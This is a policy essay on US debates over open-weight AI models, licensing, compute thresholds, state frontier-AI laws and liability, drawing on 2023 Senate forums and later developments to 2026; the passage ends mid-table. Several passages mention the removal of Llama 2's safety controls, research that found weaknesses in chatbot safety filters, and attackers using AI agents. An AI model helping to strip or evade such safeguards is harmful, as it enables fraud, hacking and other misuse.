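Ali Farhadi, head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, told the November forum on transparency that openness was a spectrum. He called a model open only if its developer released the training data, weights, training settings, test results and documentation. Meta's Llama 2 fell well short of this, as Meta did not publish the training data. Meta's licences also allowed only "some commercial uses", according to the Open Source Initiative, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Usual Suspects of Big Tech Claim AI Will Kill Us All*. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, warned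 that many companies were using talk of openness as a facade for their own interests (Surman, 2023, *AI Insight Forum*).

These differences matter because misusing a model requires only its weights, while some research also requires its training data. Researchers need the data to find where a bias came from or to check whether the model is repeating text it was trained on. A company that releases the weights but keeps the data secret therefore makes misuse possible while limiting this research.

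### The arguments for release

Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, said that people at Meta were "not zealots" about openness and kept some of their work closed. He gave four reasons for releasing models like Llama 2:

- The world would adopt some open model as its technical standard, and he wanted that standard to come from American companies that could work with their government. The next leading open model, he noted, came from Abu Dhabi.
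- Developers could build in safeguards by choosing the training data, testing the model and correcting its faults. Cloud companies could add filters to the versions that most people would use.
- Outsiders could examine an open model, find its flaws and share the fixes. He said people generally accepted that this made open-source software more secure.
- More people and businesses could use the technology, which would help smaller firms compete.

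He also set a limit. If AI systems came close to superintelligence, the balance would shift and Meta would reconsider.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, expanded on the point about standards before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023) compares a basic AI model to the software that runs the internet. Much of that software is open, so companies share a foundation and compete over what they build on it. He expected businesses and governments to adapt a few open models in the same way. Their products could stay closed, and he agreed that not every model should be open.

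Stella Biderman, who ran the non-profit EleutherAI, spoke for researchers. EleutherAI's founders began training and releasing language models after OpenAI kept GPT-3 private. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, her statement for the October forum on innovation, Biderman explained that anyone could search her group's training data to see whether a model was inventing something or repeating it. Nobody outside the company could do this with a closed model, and she said companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits.

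Biderman also described Minerva, a mathematics model that Google developed in 2022 and did not let outside mathematicians use. When EleutherAI released its own mathematics models, academics at more than a dozen universities got in touch. She rejected the idea that keeping a model closed made it safe, writing that the dangers of closed models "are just hidden".

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, thought restricting open models would leave a few large corporations in charge of AI and shut out universities, which often cannot afford to train large models. He compared open source to peer review, with thousands of people searching for flaws that might otherwise go unnoticed for a long time.

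That comparison works better for code than for weights, because nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer can read a line of code and see what it does. The comparison therefore depends on Casado's claim that recent advances had made models explainable.

Other supporters of open models had already contradicted Casado. A week earlier, Farhadi told the transparency forum, "We don't yet know why AI systems make certain decisions". At the same forum, Brooks wrote in *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that "interpretability remains a challenge". Brooks had a commercial reason to agree with Casado, because he represented Stability AI, whose open image-generating models were among the most widely used.

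METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest that the company had still not solved the problem three years later, even with full access to its own models' weights.

Open weights do help people test a model, even if they cannot read it. Surman cited researchers who had used open models to develop a way of testing safety filters and then found a weakness in popular closed chatbots. Bengio had cited the same research as evidence that developers could not make their safety limits hold. The research supports both points, because access to open models helped the researchers find the weakness, and an attacker could have used the same models to find it first. But once OpenAI knew of a flaw, it could change ChatGPT for every user, whereas nobody can change the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

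### An unusual alliance

Open models had supporters in industry, civil society and research. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published on 31 October 2023, accepted that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of closed ones. It called the idea that only tight corporate control can protect against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". More than 1,800 people eventually signed it.

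The signatories included LeCun, Andrew Ng and a member of Casado's firm, but also Deborah Raji, Arvind Narayanan, Alondra Nelson and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who generally wanted stricter rules for AI. These four had good reason to sign, because much of the evidence about present harms came from outsiders examining AI systems, which open models make easier. The signatories acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open models, so their agreement on the general principle did not settle whether Meta should have released Llama 2.

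Surman told Miller he was surprised that the discussion of open models a week later, at the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, was less divided than the public debate. He had expected others to present open models as a threat to national security and ask senators to choose between open and closed. Samir Jain, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said the real question was what responsible release looked like.

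The discussion was calm partly because none of the sixteen participants came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, and neither Bengio nor Harris was there. Surman's position also left room for compromise. He wanted every project, open or closed, to meet minimum standards for responsible release, and he asked only that liability law treat a small non-profit differently from a large company.

In his closing statement at the forum on long-term risk, Schumer said that competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, provided the leading developers took a more open approach themselves.

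### The arguments against release

Blumenthal and Hawley had set out the main objection in a letter to Zuckerberg on 6 June (U.S. Senate, 2023). The letter concerned Llama 2's predecessor, LLaMA, which Meta had released to approved researchers in February. Within days the full model appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it.

The senators agreed that open models could let outside researchers find flaws and could stop a few corporations from dominating the field. But they argued that a company can update a closed model when people abuse it, whereas an open one "will always be available to bad actors". For example, they said ChatGPT would refuse to write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, but LLaMA would write it.

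The senators thought Meta had done no meaningful risk assessment, and in their letter they asked whether the company had a policy for withholding models with certain abilities. Experts quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* saw the letter as a danger to open-source AI. Zuckerberg reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science but declined to comment further.

LeCun gave a fuller answer in September, when Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer could judge the risks before releasing a model. According to Hendrix's transcript, LeCun said an independent team within Meta had spent thousands of hours trying to make Llama 2 misbehave. Hackers had tested it at a security conference, and Meta offered rewards to anyone who reported a weakness. He added that open language models had existed for three years without causing the harm people feared.

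This was far more care than the senators had found with the first LLaMA. But such tests mainly show how a model behaves with its safeguards in place, and Harris's team had removed them. Three years without serious harm also gave limited reassurance about later models, which would be much more capable.

Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the hearing, said he was reminded of the early social media companies, which had also talked about democratising access and left the guardrails for later. He also worried that China's military and intelligence services would use whatever American companies released.

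Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought openness suited basic infrastructure such as internet protocols. For specific powerful models, he preferred OpenAI's arrangement, which let outside developers build on ChatGPT without access to its weights. OpenAI could then set rules for how ChatGPT was used, and it already excluded developers in China.

Bengio objected that open release would make other controls unworkable. He wrote that governments know where uranium is, and that they needed to know where the most advanced models were. Once a developer posts a model's weights, copies spread to many machines, and nobody can tell the government who has them or how they are being used. Limits on computing power would also achieve less, because the developer has already paid for the most expensive part of the training and others can modify the model cheaply. Bengio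 wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open.

Bengio also saw a danger in keeping every system closed. If one closed system were far ahead of all others, an authoritarian government might seize it, criminals might obtain it or its developer might lose control of it. Nobody else would then have a comparable system to use in defence. This was one reason he proposed several public laboratories.

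Casado also feared concentrated power, but his solution was to let everyone have the weights. Nobody would then control who could use a model, so nobody could cut off a dangerous user. Bengio's plan would keep the weights from terrorists, but everyone else would have to trust a small group of governments to cooperate and guard the weights well.

### How much danger does release add?

Zuckerberg's reply to Harris was a rough argument about marginal risk, the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. For example, if 50 of every 1,000 would-be fraudsters succeeded using a search engine and a closed chatbot, and 60 succeeded once they could also download an open model, the marginal risk would be the extra 10. Blaming the open model for all 60 would greatly exaggerate its effect.

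Brooks proposed a test of this kind to the Senate, which he called "incremental risk". Policymakers would first estimate how much a model's realistic abilities added to the risk of catastrophic misuse. They would then estimate how much of that risk remained after all safeguards, including filters on hosted services, laws against misuse and defensive uses of AI. Finally, they would weigh the remaining risk against what people would lose if access were restricted. He concluded that existing AI should be presumed open, though he acknowledged that open models posed special problems for preventing misuse.

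How much a new open model adds depends on what it is compared with. It may add a good deal to what people can do with an internet search. It will add less to what they can do with a closed chatbot whose safeguards they can sometimes evade, and perhaps almost nothing to what they can do with the open models already available.

Comparing each model only with the previous one can be misleading. If ten open models in a row each raise the number of successful attacks by 10%, a regulator might approve all ten because each increase looks minor, even though together they multiply the number by about 2.6.

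President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study open weights, and in 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments. Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that the White House and Congress should use "great caution" in deciding whether to regulate.

In its July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in future. It advised the government to keep collecting evidence, decide what would count as a warning sign and prepare to act if one appeared. Its conclusion applied to the models of mid-2024, and a lack of evidence for restrictions does not show that open models are safe.

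OpenAI tried to measure the added danger directly before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how its researchers retrained a model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The retrained model still performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model. Compared with other companies' open models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it was not a large advance.

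This test was more realistic than checking whether the safeguards worked, because it assumed somebody would remove them, as Harris's team had. But OpenAI was assessing its own model, and the assessment relied partly on a comparison with existing open models, which can hide a gradual increase in danger.

### What happened after the forums

Zuckerberg's hope for an American standard has fared badly. In 2023 Ding told the Intelligence Committee that Chinese models were still well behind. But Biderman had noticed an early warning sign, telling senators that only the smallest of the five largest publicly released language models came from the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best available reasoning model. By December 2026 the strongest open-weight models were Chinese and only months behind the leading closed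 American ones.

Zuckerberg could reasonably say that this happens when American companies keep their best models closed, because developers who want an open model will get one elsewhere. But Warner's fear also has some support. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an early Llama model for intelligence work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it could not take the weights back. DeepSeek and its rivals trained their leading models themselves, so the case does not show that American releases account for China's progress.

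China's progress also limits what Bengio's regulator could do. An American agency could stop Meta from releasing a model but not DeepSeek, so people could still download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier. Restricting American releases might allow a little more time to prepare defences, but lasting control would require the international agreements that Bengio also called essential.

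Meta became more cautious. In February 2025 it published a policy under which it would hold back any model it considered high-risk until it had reduced the danger. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was consistent with the limit he had set at the forum, but it did not answer Harris's complaint, because Meta was still deciding for everyone else what was safe.

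Harris's warning about biological weapons has become more relevant as open models have improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because of this danger. By late 2026 the best open models had probably overtaken it, and nobody can force people who download them to leave their protections on.

However, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues also used models without safety filters, much as someone with an open model could, and found no significant benefit for beginners. Repeating that trial with the open models of 2026 would be a far better test of the danger than Harris's demonstration was.

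The evidence of actual misuse is stronger for hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks used no new methods but were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

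In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley correctly predicted that cybercriminals would adopt open models. But criminals also used resold access to models they could not download. A company that discovers a reseller can close the account, whereas an attacker with an open model can keep using it indefinitely. To work out how much of the rise was due to open models, investigators would need to know how many attackers would otherwise have bought illegal access or kept using ordinary hacking tools.

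## Should developers need a licence?

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are public, so a government that wants to prevent a dangerous release has to act beforehand. Meta needed no outside permission to release Llama 2. Several people who spoke to senators in 2023 wanted to require developers to have a licence, which an authority could grant with conditions, refuse or withdraw. Others wanted compulsory tests without a licence, and some thought licences would mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

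### Who would decide, and when

Sam Altman proposed licensing in May, after John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses which two or three rules they would write. Altman wanted a new agency to license any AI project above a certain level of capability, and to take the licence away from a company that broke safety standards, which would include tests for dangerous abilities. He also wanted audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

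Gary Marcus proposed a process closer to how the government approves drugs. He wanted a safety review before a company released a system to 100 million people. An agency would then monitor the system and could order the company to withdraw it.

| Proposal (2023) | Who would decide | What would trigger the duty | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | A new agency, with outside auditors | A model above a set level of capability | Before release, with power to withdraw the licence later |
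| Marcus, May | A new agency, with independent scientists | Release to a very large number of people | Before wide release and afterwards |
| Brad Smith of Microsoft, May and September | A new agency | Highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | From notice of a large training run onwards |
| Dario Amodei, July | Outside testers and government security experts | Each new, more powerful model | Before public release |
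| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | An independent oversight body | General-purpose models like GPT-4, or models used in high-risk situations | Registration, then testing before deployment |
| Yoshua Bengio, December | A government regulator | A system that could be catastrophically dangerous | Before full training and before deployment |

Amodei proposed safety tests rather than licences. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July transcript, he said new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before the public could use them. He admitted that the science of testing was at an early stage, and that it was hard to find everything a system might do wrong without first releasing it widely, "which is what creates the risk". He therefore wanted Congress to fund research on measurement, partly through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

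If nobody could test for a danger reliably, a model might pass a bad test and be let through under Amodei's rule. Bengio's rule would hold it back, because he wanted the government to consider a potentially dangerous system unsafe until the developer proved otherwise, rather than having to uncover the safety problem itself. This would also give companies a strong reason to pay for safety research.

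A regulator looking for evidence of danger might have approved models like Anthropic's in 2026, while one that required evidence of safety might not have. METR considered those models probably low-risk, even though the company had not proved it. Bengio accepted that it might never be possible to guarantee perfect safety. He asked for systems to be "sufficiently safe", which leaves the regulator to decide how much evidence is enough.

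Bengio also wanted developers to prove a system was safe before full training, when they could not yet test the finished system. They could test smaller versions, but a larger model may have abilities that those lack. As a fallback, he proposed an off-switch that the regulator could trigger and the developer could not reverse.

The licence Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would have depended on how a company was run. Their outline, preserved in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required developers to maintain risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could have audited companies seeking licences. But the outline set no standard for the model itself, so a company might have met all four conditions and still released a dangerous model.

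The Blumenthal–Hawley framework gave examples, not definitions, of the models that would require a licence: GPT-4 for sophisticated general-purpose models and facial recognition for high-risk uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the government would have to define the key elements of AI before it could license AI developers. GPT-4 was an obvious example in September 2023, but it would not help regulators decide which models needed a licence once much smaller models could do the same things.

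### Would licences protect the biggest companies?

Ng thought the demand for licences was partly a business strategy. He told the December forum that large companies, including some that would rather not compete with open-source software, had an incentive to exaggerate fears about AI. He said the resulting rules, such as licensing and burdensome reporting requirements, would "pull up the ladder" on new competitors.

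IBM's Arvind Krishna had made much the same case at the first forum, arguing that licensing would raise costs, put smaller companies and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and strengthen a few incumbents. IBM was a large company, but it was not a leader in frontier models, and its business customers could use open models such as Llama 2 through its services. It therefore had a commercial reason to oppose licences, just as OpenAI may have had one to support them.

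Company motives cannot explain all the support for licences. Bengio and Russell, both academics, told the July hearing that they favoured licensing. Hawley, who co-wrote the licensing framework, said his nightmare was a world in which "one or two or three corporations" controlled AI. He pressed Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for a stake of at least 10%, and said Microsoft's share of OpenAI was approaching 49%. The largest technology companies were already gaining influence over newer AI companies without any licensing law.

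Altman replied that a licensing threshold would spare small firms. Bengio told the July hearing that training a large model cost about $100 million and that very few companies could do it. A start-up that builds a tutoring service on someone else's model would fall far below the threshold.

A threshold offers less protection to a company trying to catch up with the leaders. The company would have to satisfy the regulator for the first time just after paying for its most expensive training run, when it might have few customers, while OpenAI would already have the lawyers and safety staff. Small firms that don't need a licence themselves could also suffer if the regulator refused to let a company like Meta publish the weights of the free models they rely on.

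Microsoft's plan illustrates Ng's concern. In a May 2023 policy paper, the company suggested licensing both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. Licensing the data centres makes sense for security, since a thief who broke into one might steal the models' weights. But Microsoft was one of the few companies that already owned suitable data centres, and it rented computing power to others.

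Licensing can also lead to regulatory capture, where an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. At a hearing in May, Marcus warned about rules that looked like action but did little except keep small competitors out. The difficulty of finding independent experts was apparent at the same hearing, when Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to run the agency he had just proposed. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to send the senators recommendations.

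Blumenthal and Hawley tried to limit this risk with strict conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's staff. They also suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside that body, so that companies could not escape enforcement by influencing a single agency. These measures would have made it harder for incumbents to win over the regulator, but would not have removed their advantage.

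Opponents of a new agency wanted to build on the existing ones. Ng asked Congress to fund NIST and the Department of Energy to make the risk estimates he had called for, which would have helped any later regulator. But NIST mainly writes voluntary standards and cannot stop a model's release. Health and banking regulators can block products only in their own fields, so none of them was responsible for checking a general-purpose model before anyone had decided what to use it for.

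Blumenthal cared more about the new body's resources and its power to enforce rules than about whether it was called an agency, an administration or an office. He had warned in May that the companies would outmanoeuvre an agency without enough money and scientists. At the July hearing, Russell gave the federal Do Not Call list as an example of weak enforcement. He estimated that callers violate it hundreds of billions of times a year, perhaps even a trillion, and said the government almost never enforces it.

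Hiring enough experts would be difficult under either approach. Ng noted that AI engineers earn high salaries, so even NIST would need more money to attract them. A licensing agency would need people who could challenge a developer's scientists, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

### How a compute threshold works

Any rule for frontier models has to say which models it covers. The easiest way is to measure how much computation went into training. A language model learns from text divided into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, the computer performs about six arithmetic operations for each of the model's parameters, or weights. Roughly two of the six go into predicting the next token, and four into working out how to adjust the numbers afterwards. So:

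**Training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. The example model used 36% of that, so its developer would not have had to report it under this rule. To reach the threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens.

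Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights and what they had found in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. This partly answered Ng's complaint that size alone is a poor measure of danger, because the threshold also depended on what a model was trained on.

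The order did not create a licence. Bengio called it an important first step but noted that it required reports without imposing controls. It also did not cover the models available at the time. Blumenthal and Hawley had named GPT-4 as a model whose developer should need a licence, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the reporting threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

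### What the threshold misses

DeepSeek's R1 model, released the same day, shows that a highly capable model can take relatively little computation to train. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token. The company reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same formula, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold in Biden's order. Turning V3 into R1 took little extra training by comparison, yet R1 nearly matched OpenAI's best model.

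A fixed computation threshold would miss a growing number of capable models as training methods improve. If algorithms double in efficiency each year, as Amodei estimated, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations three years later using an eighth of the computation, which would be well below the threshold. Chips also get faster and cheaper, so more companies could afford to cross the threshold, including smaller ones it was meant to exempt.

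Training computation also leaves out the computation a model uses after training. Models like R1 often answer hard questions better by spending longer on them, which makes them more capable without adding to the total. A small amount of further training can also matter. Removing Llama 2's safety controls, for example, took far too little computation to affect any threshold.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a related objection when he vetoed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Newsom thought regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.

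Bengio knew that computation was only a stand-in for danger, but he defended using it because regulators often cannot know what a system will be able to do before someone builds it, while a developer can estimate the computation in advance. Altman would have preferred to license models according to their abilities, but that requires an existing model to test. Computation is one of the few things a regulator can use for a rule that applies before or during training.

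A threshold works best as a way to choose which models to examine. If a model above the threshold is harmless, tests can show that. A dangerous model below it is a worse problem because it may never be tested. Bengio wanted regulators to adjust the threshold as the technology became more efficient, which in practice would often mean lowering it.

### What three states made law

Congress passed no licensing law, and the states that acted chose lighter rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois built around transparency, incident reports and safety frameworks, in which developers explain publicly how they will identify and reduce catastrophic risks.

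| Law | Takes effect | Notable requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Annual independent audits, beginning in 2028 |

California and New York both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which largely addresses the objections Altman's critics raised on behalf of start-ups. New York opened registration in November 2026, when The Paypers reported the state's revenue threshold and reporting deadline in *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois law also applies to large frontier developers and was the first state law to require annual audits of them, according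 to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

None of the three requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework and can face a penalty for breaking it. This gives the developer some reason to follow the framework, but also a reason to commit to less in it. An auditor can find that a company followed its framework exactly even if the framework was weak.

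Incident reports have a different limitation, because a company can report only what it has noticed. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 incident until August. A requirement to search for such incidents might have led the company to find it sooner, but a shorter deadline would not have.

Even so, these laws could provide evidence that senators lacked in 2023. Regulators will see how often serious incidents happen, and in Illinois auditors will check whether companies keep their promises. If Congress later writes a licensing standard, it will have more to work from than companies' own assurances.

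On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding, government-set safety standards. They welcomed the companies' recent voluntary disclosures but thought these would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". They wanted compulsory independent audits and asked Congress to leave states free to go further.

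### Licensing the auditors instead

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the idea of federal approval in September 2025. Their new bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Developers would have to enter these models in a federal evaluation programme, and anyone who deployed one without taking part would be fined $1 million a day. The bill was narrower than their 2023 framework, which also covered smaller models in high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

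An earlier group of senators, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King, had also concentrated on the largest models and wanted developers to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers. According to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Reed's office, either an agency or a federal coordinating body could oversee the rules, so supporters of new safeguards did not first have to agree whether to create a new agency.

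The Trump administration rejected compulsory approval. In his executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the president wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for AI models.

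Trump's AI executive order set up voluntary federal oversight, Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. According to Akin's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the government would get access to certain frontier models for 30 days before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts. Government experts could therefore do some of the testing Amodei had asked for, but developers would not have to pass it.

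In the House, a June 2026 discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have required large frontier developers to hire an outside evaluator, and the evaluator would have needed the licence. Roll Call (2026) reported that these evaluators would check a developer twice a year and send the results to NIST's AI centre. A developer that ignored the audit rules could owe up to $1 million a day. NetChoice, a technology industry group, generally supported the draft but was concerned about the audits.

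Obernolte kept the idea in the FRONTIER Act, which he introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, but the total includes later fine-tuning and other substantial changes as well as the original training. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) then sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside checks |
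|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether the developer follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, plus a licensed evaluator's judgement of whether its safety measures are adequate |

A developer has to meet both financial tests to enter a tier. This protects small companies better than a compute threshold alone, but a laboratory could spend $20 billion of investors' money on a very powerful model and still avoid both tiers if it had almost nothing to sell.

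The bill's standard of safety is also much weaker than Bengio's. It would treat a very large developer's precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A model that promised enormous benefits could therefore be acceptable despite a considerable risk of disaster. Bengio's drug comparison also involves weighing benefits against risks, but people cannot opt out of an engineered pandemic the way they can usually refuse a drug.

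The companies would pay the evaluators who judge them, which could tempt evaluators to be lenient. To guard against this, Obernolte's bill would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the AI industry. An evaluator could also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended a proper remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives evaluators a strong reason to record the problems they find.

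Officials would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them would spare companies as computing became cheaper. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, officials would need a new law from Congress to lower the thresholds and include those models. Bengio had wanted a threshold that officials could raise or lower as the danger changed.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September 2026. In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and let states pass stronger laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan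 AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The outline also includes an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had proposed a similar power in July. His bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). These powers resemble Bengio's off-switch but don't include his requirement that developers prove safety first. An official would have to recognise the danger in time, and the order would not stop copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

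## Who should pay when AI causes harm?

Licences and safety tests aim to prevent harm, while liability law makes someone compensate the victims afterwards. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. At the sixth Insight Forum, in November 2023, participants disagreed about which company should pay and how much a victim should have to prove. They also disagreed about Section 230, an internet law from 1996 that might block some lawsuits.

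### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under a negligence rule, victims have to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict liability, even a careful defendant pays, so victims only have to prove that its product or activity caused the harm. American courts have long applied strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

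Product liability, the law on defective goods, draws on both rules. In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Mutale Nkonde described three kinds of defect to the forum. A manufacturing defect is a mistake in production, such as a loose wheel on one toy in a batch. A design defect affects every copy. A marketing defect is a failure to give proper instructions or warn of a hidden danger.

A chatbot's users generally share the same model, so liability claims mostly concern its design or warnings. To win a design claim, victims in many states have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, which is close to proving negligence. Nkonde thought this burden was too heavy for ordinary consumers, who cannot see how an AI system works.

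In 2023 it was unclear whether product liability covered AI. Mackenzie Arnold, who wrote *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) for the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, said courts had avoided the question for over a decade. Arnold wanted Congress to declare that AI systems are products.

### What each rule makes a developer do

Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss, and a $2 million precaution would remove the danger. The expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed much the same comparison as a test of negligence. Under his test, a company is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent.

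| Rule | Expected cost to the developer if it skips the precaution | Cost if it takes the precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $2 million | Skip it |
| Negligence | $5 million | $2 million | Take it |
| Strict liability | $5 million | $2 million | Take it |

Negligence and strict liability lead to the same choice here because the precaution eliminates the danger. If it only halved the danger, it would still be worth taking, but an expected loss of $2.5 million would remain. Under negligence, a developer that took the precaution would owe nothing, and the victims would bear that loss. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for both the precaution and the remaining loss, an expected total of $4.5 million. If the developer expected to earn $3 million from the model, it would release the model under negligence and abandon it under strict liability.

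If strict liability leads a developer to abandon a model, that is the right result when the model's harm outweighs its benefits. But if users gain far more from the model than they pay for it, strict liability could keep a useful product off the market. Gary Shapiro, who ran the Consumer Technology Association, made a broader version of this objection on its behalf in *Written Statement of Gary Shapiro* (2023). He warned that new legal burdens and opportunistic lawsuits would delay AI's benefits and help China take the lead.

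Neither rule works properly if the developer cannot pay. A company with $150 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected payment is $1.5 million and it saves money by skipping the $2 million precaution. In this example, any company worth less than $200 million would do the same.

Even the largest companies may be too small to pay for a catastrophe. If an engineered pandemic would cost $5 trillion and has a 1% chance of happening, the expected loss is $50 billion. A developer worth $500 billion can't pay more than it is worth, so it would expect to pay at most $5 billion. It would therefore reject a $10 billion precaution that was well worth taking. This is the main reason liability cannot replace the advance checks that Bengio wanted.

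Liability also deters less when victims cannot prove what caused their injury. If they could prove it only 30% of the time, the developer in the first example would expect to pay $1.5 million instead of $5 million and would again skip the precaution. Strict liability does not solve this, because victims still have to prove the cause even though they no longer have to prove carelessness.

Compulsory insurance would help with the problem of payment. In *Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, Carson (2026) proposed it to the Senate, with premiums based on a system's capability and risk. An insurer covering the full $500 million would charge at least $5 million without the precaution and much less with it, so even a small developer would have a reason to take the precaution. But the insurer would have to check that the precaution was in place and estimate the danger, which is hard when there are few past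 claims. Also, no insurer has enough money to cover a $5 trillion loss.

### Who in the chain should pay?

Several companies may contribute to one AI product. Jain (2023), in *Statement of Samir Jain*, distinguished the compiler of the training data, the creator of the model, the developer of an application built on it and the deployer that offers the application to consumers. He thought liability should depend on what caused the harm and who was best placed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

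In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a model that another company trained partly on a supplier's medical data. The chatbot tells a customer to take a dangerous dose of a medicine. Jain's approach could put the responsibility in any of four places.

| What went wrong | Who could best have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The data listed ten times the safe dose | The data supplier |
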